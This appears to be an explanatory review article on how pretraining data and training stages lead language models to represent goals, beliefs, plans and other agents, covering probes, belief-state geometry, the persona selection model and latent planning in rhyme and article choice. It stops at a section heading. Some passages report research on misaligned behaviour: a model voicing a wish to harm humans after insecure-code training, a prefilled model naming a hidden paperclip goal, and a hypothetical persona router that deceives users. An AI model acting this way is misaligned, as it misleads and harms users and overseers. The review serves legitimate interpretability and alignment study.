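# Which parts of pretraining data push language models toward agentic representations

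## What are agentic representations, and how could training data shape them?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, the pretraining corpus, and during training it forms internal structure that nobody wrote by hand. Some of this structure handles spelling or grammar, and some resembles what an agent needs to pursue an outcome: a record of the present situation, a goal, a plan, and an idea of what other agents believe and want. An agentic representation is internal structure that encodes any of these and that the model can use to choose its output.

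Pretraining documents include encyclopedia articles, forum arguments, novels, program code, chess games and, increasingly, logs of AI agents at work. Developers choose the mixture, so it matters to them which kinds of document lead to which kinds of structure in the model.

### How a language model predicts text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally describes a language model as a probability distribution over the next token given the tokens so far, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). After "She put the keys in her", a decent model gives "pocket" a high probability and "volcano" a very low one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to lower the average of −log p over the corpus, where p is the probability the model gave the true next token. This penalty is small when p is high and large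 when p is close to zero. Since the penalty depends only on these probabilities, if a model comes to represent goals or plans during training, the likely reason is that doing so helps with prediction.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out the usual way to picture this: each component takes in the vector, computes something, and adds its result back. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and there is one for every token position. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, write it as

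h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + m(ℓ, t) + Σⱼ aⱼ(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the stream after layer ℓ at position t. The term m comes from a small network that works on one position at a time, and each aⱼ comes from an attention head, a component that takes information from position t and the positions before it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The numbers it computes along the way are its internal activations, which change with the input, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

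*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the residual stream to an addressable computer memory that attention heads can read from and write to. If a model keeps a record of where the keys are, that record has to be stored in the residual stream's vectors. Moving information from one position to a later one takes an attention step, and each such step uses up a layer, so a goal that forms in the upper layers at one word has few layers left in which to affect the words after it. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that models get around this by repeatedly recomputing the goal from the text, so a transformer may "have a goal" without holding one steady state.

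### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, with different data in each. The Olmo 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI is a convenient example because its developers released the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages make up 76.1% of that mixture, academic documents 13.6%, code 6.89% and encyclopedic text 0.04%. The rest is mostly mathematics.

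The published mixture has no separate categories for stories, conversations and game records, which matter more for agency than the categories it does list. Presumably most of this text is counted under "web pages", which the Olmo team sorted by topic and quality but not by format. So even for a fully open model, it takes further work to find out how much fiction or dialogue the model learned from.

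Midtraining comes next. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data mixed into general text. The model still learns by predicting the next token. Olmo 3's midtraining mixture has 100 billion tokens. Roughly a fifth is synthetic mathematics, another fifth is code, about 8% is written-out reasoning and about 6% is instructions with responses. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately kept such structured tasks out of the main pretraining stage, partly because task data tend to have an outsized effect on test results, which can distort comparisons between other data sources. After midtraining, a further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, teaches the model to handle long documents.

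The result is a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant or an agent. The Olmo team trained the model on example responses, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that pass a check.

Logs of agents at work used to appear mainly in post-training, but they are now used earlier. The midtraining recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), for example, includes 39.4 billion tokens of them. A researcher who finds a plan inside a recent base model therefore can't assume it comes from ordinary web text, because the model may have learned to plan from agent logs in the last small part of its training.

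### The four parts, in a search for lost keys

In a short story, Maya is late for work and cannot find her keys. She has already searched the hall. She thinks she left them in her coat, which hangs in the kitchen, so she decides to try the coat first and then the sofa. But while she was in the shower, her brother Tom moved the keys to a drawer.

A model that follows this story well would have use for four things:

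- the world state: the keys are in the drawer, the coat is in the kitchen, and Maya has searched the hall
- a goal: Maya has her keys
- a plan: the coat, then the sofa
- a model of another agent: Maya believes that the keys are in her coat, and Tom knows that they are not.

Suppose the next sentence begins "Maya hurried to the". The sensible continuation is "kitchen", even though the keys are really in the drawer. To predict this, a model has to combine what Maya wants with what she wrongly believes. The same four parts apply if the model itself does the searching, for example by issuing commands in a text game. The goal and the plan then steer the model's own actions, and Tom is the other agent.

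The scheme resembles the older belief-desire-intention model from philosophy, which Andreas uses to describe the people who write the text language models learn from. In that model, a belief can be a probability distribution over states of the world, a desire can be an ordering of possible future states, and an intention can be a commitment about how to behave to reach a preferred state. Representing another agent means representing its beliefs, desires and intentions.

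Researchers have tried to make each part precise enough to test. For the world state, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network computes the robot's place on a simplified floor plan and uses it to choose movements. To count as a world model, the simplified state must affect the network's output and must not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. The second condition matters because finding "drawer" in a model's activity shows very little if a story has just stated that the keys are in the drawer.

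Sen Sharma and colleagues require a goal to be a state that exists before the action, that different means can satisfy, and that lasts while the action is under way. Maya's goal meets all three criteria because it precedes her first step, she could pursue it by searching or by asking Tom, and it guides her until she has the keys. The paper does not draw a sharp line between goals and plans. It treats "goal" and "intent" as the same thing and mostly studies the next sub-task in a piece of code, which others might call a step in a plan.

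*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes it favours. In a language model, the plan may be for only a single word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning as an internal representation that causes a particular later word or concept and also shapes the text leading up to it.

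The usual test case for modelling another agent is false belief. Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to keep track of what Sally believes after the facts have changed without her knowing. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) adapts this test for language models. Two characters each fill an opaque container, and the model has to answer what one of them believes is in the other's.

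The four parts don't necessarily appear together in a text. For example, a train timetable describes a changing situation without mentioning what anyone wants, while a love letter expresses a lot of desire but may say almost nothing about where anything is. This is the main reason to expect different kinds of text to contribute different parts.

### Planning, representing agents, and being inclined to act

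Evidence about "agency" in language models often runs together three questions.

One is whether a model can plan, which means choosing steps because they lead to an outcome. A model can have this ability without using it for anything in particular.

Another is whether a model represents the agents described in text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a pretrained model to an author who has to work out the psychology of many characters, which they call personas. In one of their examples, a base model continues a story in which David's former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model has him write a lukewarm reference. To produce that, it needs some representation of David's ambition and of what his colleague does not know, but it does not need any ambition of its own. Andreas claims only that models sometimes infer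 approximate and partial representations of the agents behind a text or within it.

The remaining question is which goals a model tends to pursue when it is the one acting. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do).

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to which of these is at issue. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, so failure doesn't show whether it was pursuing the goal. A system with the wrong goal may also behave well for as long as that is useful to it. They tested a language model in a grid of squares drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the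 key and reached its destination in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still reached the destination in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17% of them. The success rate doesn't show whether the model had a small stray goal or was just distracted.

Ngo and colleagues give a clearer case, from earlier work by Langosco and others on a game-playing agent (not a language model). The agent earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box took one key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers later made them plentiful, the agent still collected far more than it could use. Its skill had carried over to the new setting, but it was pursuing a different goal from the intended one. Better planning would not have fixed this and might have made it worse.

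A change in training data could in principle affect a model's representations of agents, its ability to plan, or its inclination to act as an agent without affecting the other two. Removing fiction might weaken a model's grasp of false beliefs without harming its ability to plan a route, while stories about treacherous machines might change how it behaves as an assistant without changing how well it plans. The three are also connected. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one persona from the many that a model learned in pretraining, so a character it could once only describe may become the one it acts out. If they are right, learning to represent agents is one way a model can become inclined to act like one. They are unsure how complete this account is, and leave open whether a model could have some source of agency outside any persona.

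### Kinds of text that might matter

Eight kinds of data come up repeatedly in this research. There is a plausible reason to expect each one to have an effect, but that is not yet evidence that it does.

- Factual records, such as encyclopedia entries and reports, state what exists, where it is and what happened to it, which is raw material for a world state.
- Worked procedures, such as solved sums and repair instructions, show how one step leads to the next. Marks and colleagues note that to continue a worked answer to "347 × 28" a model has to grasp the method of multiplication.
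- Code has exact consequences, and an early line often makes sense only because of what a later one will do with it.
- Game and route records list moves without describing the position that results, so a good predictor has to keep track of it.
- Dialogue puts together people who know and want different things, and each reply depends on the difference.
- Fiction spells out motives, schemes and mistaken beliefs that a bare report of the same events would leave out.
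- Writing about AI describes the kind of thing that an assistant will later be told it is. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is a study of whether such descriptions become self-fulfilling.
- Trajectory data, meaning step-by-step records of an agent's actions and of what its environment returned, show plans meeting results, including bad ones.

Trajectories are also the hardest of the eight to obtain. *MidTool* (2026) observes that many web pages, PDFs and code files describe tools and workflows but don't record anyone using them, and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes suitable trajectories as scarce and concentrated in a narrow range of tasks. Both projects therefore generate synthetic trajectories. This blurs the categories, because a synthetic trajectory may be made from a manual or a code repository.

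### Linking structure to data

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact, such as which room the keys are in, from a model's internal activations. The simplest kind, described in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), multiplies the activations by learned weights and converts the sum into a probability. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To check that, researchers use a causal intervention, in which they overwrite some of the activations, often with activations recorded on a different text, and see whether the output changes as expected.

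Neither method shows where the structure came from. Data attribution estimates this by asking how a model would differ if particular training examples were removed or given more weight. An exact answer would require retraining the model without each example, which usually takes far too much computation, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. Most methods therefore approximate the answer. Influence functions, for instance, calculate the effect of giving one example slightly more weight.

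Data ablation measures the effect of whole categories of text by actually training models on different mixtures and comparing them. The Olmo team used a version that needs less compute to choose its midtraining data. It continued training one copy of a model on 5 billion tokens from a candidate source plus 5 billion tokens of web text, and another copy on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Because both copies receive the same amount of extra training, a difference between them is evidence that the candidate source had an effect. However, the test only shows what that source adds to a model that has already learned from trillions of other tokens, so text that matters early in training could look unimportant.

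## Why would predicting human text teach a model about agents?

If training leads a model to represent agents, it is probably because doing so helps the model predict text. Andreas explained in 2022 why it should help.

### The argument from authorship

His argument has roughly five steps:

1. People write most texts, and they write them for a reason. A writer with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I to communicate something, and the text U is the result.
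2. The corpus contains only U, but the missing parts leave traces. The internet contradicts itself constantly, while a single document mostly doesn't, because one person wrote it in one state of mind.
3. The start of a document is therefore evidence about its author, and the author's state of mind is evidence about how the document continues.
4. A model that infers this state and uses it will predict better than a model that doesn't.
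5. Training favours better prediction, so it should tend to produce models that make this inference, at least approximately.

In symbols, a model learns an approximation of

p(U) = Σ p(U | I) · p(I | B, D) · p(B, D)

where the sum runs over every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions an author might have.

Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes rutabagas are sentient, so ordinary facts about vegetables don't help much in predicting the next words. Guessing what else someone who does believe it would think helps more.

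He concludes that models sometimes infer such states and that the inferred states then influence what the models write, much as a person's intentions influence what they say.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. The earlier steps show that inferring the author would be useful, but they don't show that training will find this solution or rule out a simpler method that works nearly as well. Andreas notes that systems that learn hidden variables without labels often learn the wrong ones. The first step is also an idealisation, because automated processes write some internet text without anyone intending anything by it.

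If the argument is right, the pressure to represent agents should be strongest in texts where the next words depend heavily on someone's aims.

### A worked example with seekers and wanderers

Suppose every document in a corpus records one author's walk, step by step. Half the authors are seekers, who want to reach a goal and step toward it with probability 0.9. The other half are wanderers, who step toward it with probability 0.5. No document includes its author's type.

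A seeker takes three goalward steps in a row with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and a wanderer does so with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. Since the two types are equally common, the chance that an author who has just done this is a seeker is

0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) = 0.854

and the chance that the fourth step is also goalward is

0.854 × 0.9 + 0.146 × 0.5 = 0.841

| Steps so far | Chance the author is a seeker | Chance the next step is goalward |
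|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| One toward | 0.643 | 0.757 |
| Two toward | 0.764 | 0.806 |
| Three toward | 0.854 | 0.841 |
| Three toward, then one away | 0.538 | 0.715 |

A predictor that ignored the author's type could do no better than to forecast a 0.7 chance of a step toward the goal every time. After three steps toward the goal, its average penalty on the next step would be 0.491 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.437 for a predictor that tracks the type. Training pushes the model to track the type because doing so lowers this penalty.

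So the predictor needs a variable for the author's type, but it doesn't need a preference between the outcomes. A preference that pushed up its forecasts of the author arriving would raise its average penalty. The same idea is behind proposals for a "Scientist AI", which would predict and explain without pursuing goals.

The example leaves out part of the task, because the predictor needs the goal's location to tell whether a step moves toward it. If authors have different goals and don't state them, the predictor also has to infer each author's goal.

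It also shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. If q is the chance that the author is a seeker, the forecast is 0.5 + 0.4q, so anyone who knows the forecast can calculate q. A probe that recovers q from a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model represents authors, because the model might represent only the forecast.

### The evidence in 2022

To demonstrate the argument on a small scale, Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believe one list of propositions, some believe another, and some believe both. Each article consists of ten propositions from one author. He trained an LSTM, a type of network common before transformers, on 10,000 of these articles without labels showing who wrote each one.

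A linear probe on the network's activity at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. This is about as good as any reader could do if the lists are equally long, don't overlap and use one token per proposition, because an author who believes everything will then pick five propositions from the same list about one time in sixteen. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, the network produced that author's propositions 89% of the time.

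For real text, Andreas relied on earlier experiments. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a reviewer was positive or negative. It matched the reviewers' ratings with 92% accuracy, although the network was trained without them, and setting the unit's value changed the sentiment of the text the network wrote. In a 2021 study that he co-wrote with Li and Nye, editing a model's representation of a beaker from full to empty stopped the model from writing instructions to pour the beaker out.

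His evidence about desires was weaker. Lin and colleagues had asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. This fits the idea that the model simulates different authors, but nobody looked inside the model to check.

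Andreas called all of these "narrow slices" of what an agent's state would contain. The networks were also small or old by present standards.

### Could surface patterns be enough?

A sceptic can accept that models predict text well but deny that they infer anything about its authors. In the seeker example, a predictor could just keep a score, adding 0.59 for each step toward the goal and subtracting 1.61 for each step away. This score is the logarithm of the odds that the author is a seeker, so in this simple case the surface pattern and the inference are the same. They differ when the wording or the situation changes, or when two different beliefs about the source lead to the same forecast.

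Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested the last of these cases. They trained small transformers on strings from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and emit a token with each move. The best possible reader keeps a probability for each hidden state, known together as a belief state, and updates it after each token x:

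η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the old belief state, T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another, and dividing by ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1** makes the new probabilities sum to one. The walkers are a special case in which the hidden state never changes. One step toward the goal turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.45, 0.25), and dividing by 0.7 gives (0.643, 0.357), as in the table.

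One of their processes has many different belief states that lead to the same next-token forecast. The distances between the transformer's internal representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched the distances between forecasts (R² = 0.31). So the transformer kept distinctions that predicting the next token didn't require.

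These distinctions were missing from the last layer, though, and appeared only when the researchers looked at all the layers together. This fits a theorem in *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) that, for some sources of text, the final representation of a next-token predictor need not be a belief state. Next-token training can produce belief states, but it doesn't guarantee them in every layer.

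*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in six ordinary open models. Without further training, the researchers gave each model 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden processes. Linear probes recovered the belief state with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. When the researchers overwrote a model's activations to match a different belief state, its predictions moved toward those implied by that state. Using a random belief state had no such effect.

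Short-range patterns still account for some of this. The main model's predictions were typically only about as accurate as those of a rule that looks at the last three to five letters. The activations usually contained more information about the hidden state than such patterns would explain. The source was also a random process emitting the letters F, Q and V, which is very different from a person with a goal.

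*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. A teacher model wrote ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable with eight values influenced its word choice, and a small transformer learned from that text alone. A probe on the small transformer identified the variable's current value 57.7% of the time, against 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the teacher. The probe's R² for the whole belief state was 0.49, but a control model trained on text in which the values followed one another at random reached 0.41. Most of the result therefore seems to come from recognising the current value by its vocabulary, and only a small part from knowing how the values change.

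*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studied a hidden variable that, unlike those above, is a human intention. In Kwon's messages, somebody shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The last lines are identical in both cases, and only an earlier clause differs. Probes distinguished the two intentions in all six models tested, even with phrasings that the probe had not been trained on, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance.

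Two of Kwon's results bear on Andreas's conclusions. Probes were already 99% accurate in the base versions of two of the models, so this representation comes from pretraining. In one model that tended to offer unwanted feedback, strengthening a closely related direction in its activations raised the share of replies that respected a wish for recognition from 65% to 98%. However, Kwon tested only one narrow contrast, and a sender who writes "be blunt" has nearly stated the intention. When Kwon only implied the intention, by describing the object as a birthday present or part of a portfolio, probes were still right 87–95% of the time, though counting words now reached 65% accuracy.

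The strongest reply to the sceptic is probably the mechanism that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama-3-70B-Instruct for stories about what two characters believe. The model tags each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. To answer a question, it uses the tags to identify the right drink, then retrieves the word from earlier in the text. To check this, the researchers copied activations from a run on a story where the right answer was tea into a run on a story where it was coffee. In the middle layers, this changed the answer to beer, the other drink in the coffee story, which stood in the position that the copied tag picked out. It's hard to see how a memorised association between words would produce this. The test used only 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, so it doesn't measure how often the model succeeds.

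Surface patterns are therefore not a full explanation, at least for these tasks. There is much less evidence about the long-term aims of real authors, which are harder to label and test.

### Representing an agent is not being one

The other objection grants that models represent agents and denies that this makes them agents.

Andreas agrees. His encyclopedia model can be made to write like any of the encyclopedia's authors, but as a whole it has no coherent view of its toy world, and he says it is clearly not an agent with an intention to communicate. According to *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), Shanahan and colleagues took the related position in 2023 that much of a model's apparent goal-directedness comes from playing a role that the prompt specifies.

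A model may represent something about an author without using it to answer a question. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers less sensitive to the difference on average. Kwon found a similar gap in three of his six models, which encoded people's wish for recognition but often offered them criticism.

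Even so, a represented character can come to control what a system does. If a developer connects a model to tools and has it continue the text of one character, that character's choices become actions. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic is an account of how one character gains this control.

### The persona selection model

According to this account, the personas in a base model include many versions of the "Assistant" that might answer a user's question, each with some probability. Post-training works as evidence about which version is the right one. If the training data pair an input x with a response y, the update is roughly

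P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) · P(y | x, persona)

The seeker calculation applies here too, with training examples in place of steps. Each example makes personas that would have given response y more likely and other personas less likely. On this account, we predict what the finished system will do by asking what the Assistant would do. The account allows post-training to add new abilities and the Assistant to vary between conversations.

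Marks and colleagues first point to how models generalise. Training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm humans. They reason that someone who inserts vulnerabilities without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes malicious personas more likely. Training on the same code doesn't have this effect when the user's prompt in the training data asks for insecure code. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names claimed that the United States has 38 states, as though it were the nineteenth century.

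These explanations are weaker because they came after the results. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the same reasoning could perhaps have explained the opposite result. The bird-name result is harder to dismiss because few modern writers use those names. The effect of asking for insecure code is also harder to dismiss, because the code stays the same and only what it implies about its writer changes.

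Behaviour provides some further evidence. When someone asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers began a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal. Experiments that add writing about AI to the training data, or remove it, can test more directly where such behaviour comes from.

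Evidence also comes from inside the models. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to split a model's activity into features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature in Claude Opus 4.5 is active both when the Assistant withholds information and in stories about characters who conceal their thoughts. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controls the malicious behaviour that emerges after training on insecure code is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' activity that separates Assistant-like behaviour from other behaviour. This direction already exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people.

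Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may overestimate how much models rely on features inherited from pretraining, because those features may be easier to interpret than the ones post-training creates.

### Is there agency beyond the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities for how complete the persona selection model might be. The model would matter most if it were complete, because the Assistant's goals would then be the only goals in the system.

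On one view, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. On an intermediate view, post-training might create a simple router that switches between personas in ways that serve a goal none of them has. For example, a model trained to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics could learn to play a character who lies, or to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the system deceives the user even though no character is lying.

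The evidence is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued it, as a base model might. This is evidence against the idea that the model contains a hidden agent that pursues its aims in every context.

But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed preferences in text that wasn't the Assistant's. In one test message, a user promises to flip a coin, where heads means a harmless probability problem and tails means planning to poison a city's water. When asked to continue the user's message with the result of the flip, the model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. The effect held over many variants, while the base model typically gave each side about 50%. Dumas interprets this as the Assistant persona steering the text outside its own turn. It could also mean that the model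 as a whole has acquired the Assistant's preferences, or that it has learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Agency can arise without personas. Networks that start from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues expect language models to reuse the characters they already have, because this is an easy way to fit the post-training data. But they think this may become less likely as post-training grows, and they note that it already grew substantially during 2025. If more of a system's goals come from post-training, the people and characters in its pretraining corpus will explain less of what it tries to do.

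## How can researchers tell that a model plans internally?

A model could infer what an author or character wants and still choose each word without planning ahead. It plans when it chooses something to include later in the text and that choice shapes the words in between. Researchers usually test for this with a single later word, because a word is easy to recognise and replace. They disagree about what counts as evidence, and they find much less planning with stricter tests than with looser ones.

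### Why reading the future is not enough

Hanna and Ameisen argue that finding a future token in a model's activity doesn't show that the model is planning. Their example is a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on its activity at "0" could correctly predict that a 6 will come three tokens later, but the model doesn't need a plan to write the 6, because each number follows from the one before. The probe itself may have learned how the sequence continues, and even if the model's activity does contain the information, the model may not use it.

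Much of the earlier evidence for planning came from probes. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported that probes of a model's activity on a prompt can predict properties of its whole response, such as its length, the character it will choose for a story or its answer to a multiple-choice question. They described this as planning.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated one experiment of this type and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduces an animal. They then used a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which of four common animals the model would pick. The probe's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer of Llama-3-8B.

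The researchers then replaced all of the activations at that last token with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probe had found a plan, the story should have switched to the other animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change at all. The choice might have been stored at an earlier token, which the swap didn't affect, but the stories gave little sign of a plan either. For example, one introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

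### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen turn their definition of latent planning into two conditions. After a model has read n tokens, its representation of a later token or concept t must do both of these things:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
- **Backward planning:** it causes the model to write a context in which t fits.

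In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, because the model can predict the intervening word "is" without representing Austin.

Both conditions are causal, so testing them requires an intervention. They are also modest, since a model can meet both with a target two tokens away, and neither requires an ordered series of steps like Maya's plan to try the coat and then the sofa.

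### How a model arrives at "an accountant"

The simplest case that meets both conditions involves English articles. Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", after one completed example to show the format. The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it names the profession, and the right choice depends on the name.

To see how models do this, the researchers used transcoders. A transcoder imitates one of the small networks inside a model's layers but, like a sparse autoencoder, works through a large set of features that are easier to interpret. The researchers then calculated how much each active feature directly raises the activity of later ones. The resulting diagram is called a circuit. In Qwen-3 14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, the circuit for this sentence runs as follows:

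1. At the word "is", before the model has written anything, features for accounting are active.
2. These activate features that make "accountant" a more likely output.
3. Those features activate others that favour "an" over "a".
4. The model writes "an", and "accountant" can follow.

So the representation of "accountant" contributes both to the word itself and to the article that has to come before it.

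One simpler explanation is that the accounting features resemble the model's output vector for "an" and so favour it directly, without step 3. To test this, the researchers changed the accounting features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, and boosting the accounting features now hurt as often as it helped, so the intermediate features matter.

Alternatively, the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen think this is unlikely because they found similar features in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is not a natural unit. Their argument is reasonable, but the evidence comes from a different task, so it doesn't settle the question for articles.

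### Planning in larger and smaller Qwen-3 models

The article test used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always chose "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the useful measure is recall of "an", the share of "an" cases the model got right.

The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Recall of "an" rose through the 4B and 8B models but passed 80% only in the 14B model. Recall of "a" was above 80% at every size.

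Hanna and Ameisen then intervened on the planning features, such as those for "accountant". When a model had answered correctly, they set these features to zero, and the probability of the right article fell. When a model had failed, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability rose sharply. Both effects appeared almost only in the "an" cases, presumably because "a" is the default and needs no plan. As a control, they changed randomly chosen features in the same way. Setting these to zero occasionally did some harm, but boosting them didn't help.

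Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they have part of the mechanism. When they failed on an "an" case, far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded.

A second task shows that small models can work out an answer without using it in time to choose the right verb. The model read that some animals were present and some had left, and it had to continue "Now there" with "is" or "are". Small models generally chose "are" even when one animal remained, and then wrote the correct number, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". Models with 8 billion parameters or more always chose "is" when one animal remained.

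Results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. Recall of "la" never rose above 60%, few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word that suits the noun after it, like "head" in "four head of cattle". Swapping in the planning features from another sentence changed the measure word to the expected one about 20% of the time in the smallest model and 52% in the largest, but this test used only ten sentences.

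Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal. The article circuit and the rhyming circuit they found are different mechanisms, and a model can have one without the other. If they are right, training text that helps a model learn one kind of planning may not help it much with another.

### Rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in open models

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires planning two tokens ahead. The best-known evidence of planning further ahead comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and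 colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed, from "like a starving" to "a powerful", which is evidence of backward planning as well as forward planning.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of planning in Qwen-3, using 985 first lines of couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, but mostly without planning the rhyme in advance. In the larger models, the rhyme has little influence on the start of the second line. Features that detect the approaching end of that line then direct attention back to the end of the first line. Features for the sound there, such as "-ayed", activate similar features in the second line, which lead to a word like "laid".

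To test for forward planning, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened the features for a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features influence a word several tokens later.

Hanna and Ameisen tested for backward planning by checking whether the intervention made the rest of the line fit the new rhyme better. They removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under the intervention, then had the model finish each one while still pushing it toward the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. So although the intervention changed the earlier words, it didn't make them suit the new rhyme any better.

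They did find signs of planning over shorter distances. Strengthening a feature for "night" during a children's story made the model write "She saw a cat in the night", where the words "in the" lead up to "night". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of such attempts produced coherent text that contained the target word and had adapted to it.

It's hard to say why the results for Haiku and Qwen-3 differ. The models were trained differently and are probably different sizes, and Hanna and Ameisen used a simpler type of transcoder. Their rule for finding rhyme features also missed a fair number, which could have weakened the intervention.

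The same poem does not lead every model to plan. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes just as well. However, features for "habit" had an effect only at the last step, where they combined cues about sound with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". The researchers call this improvisation. A reader could not tell from the two poems alone which model had planned.

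### A planning site at the line break

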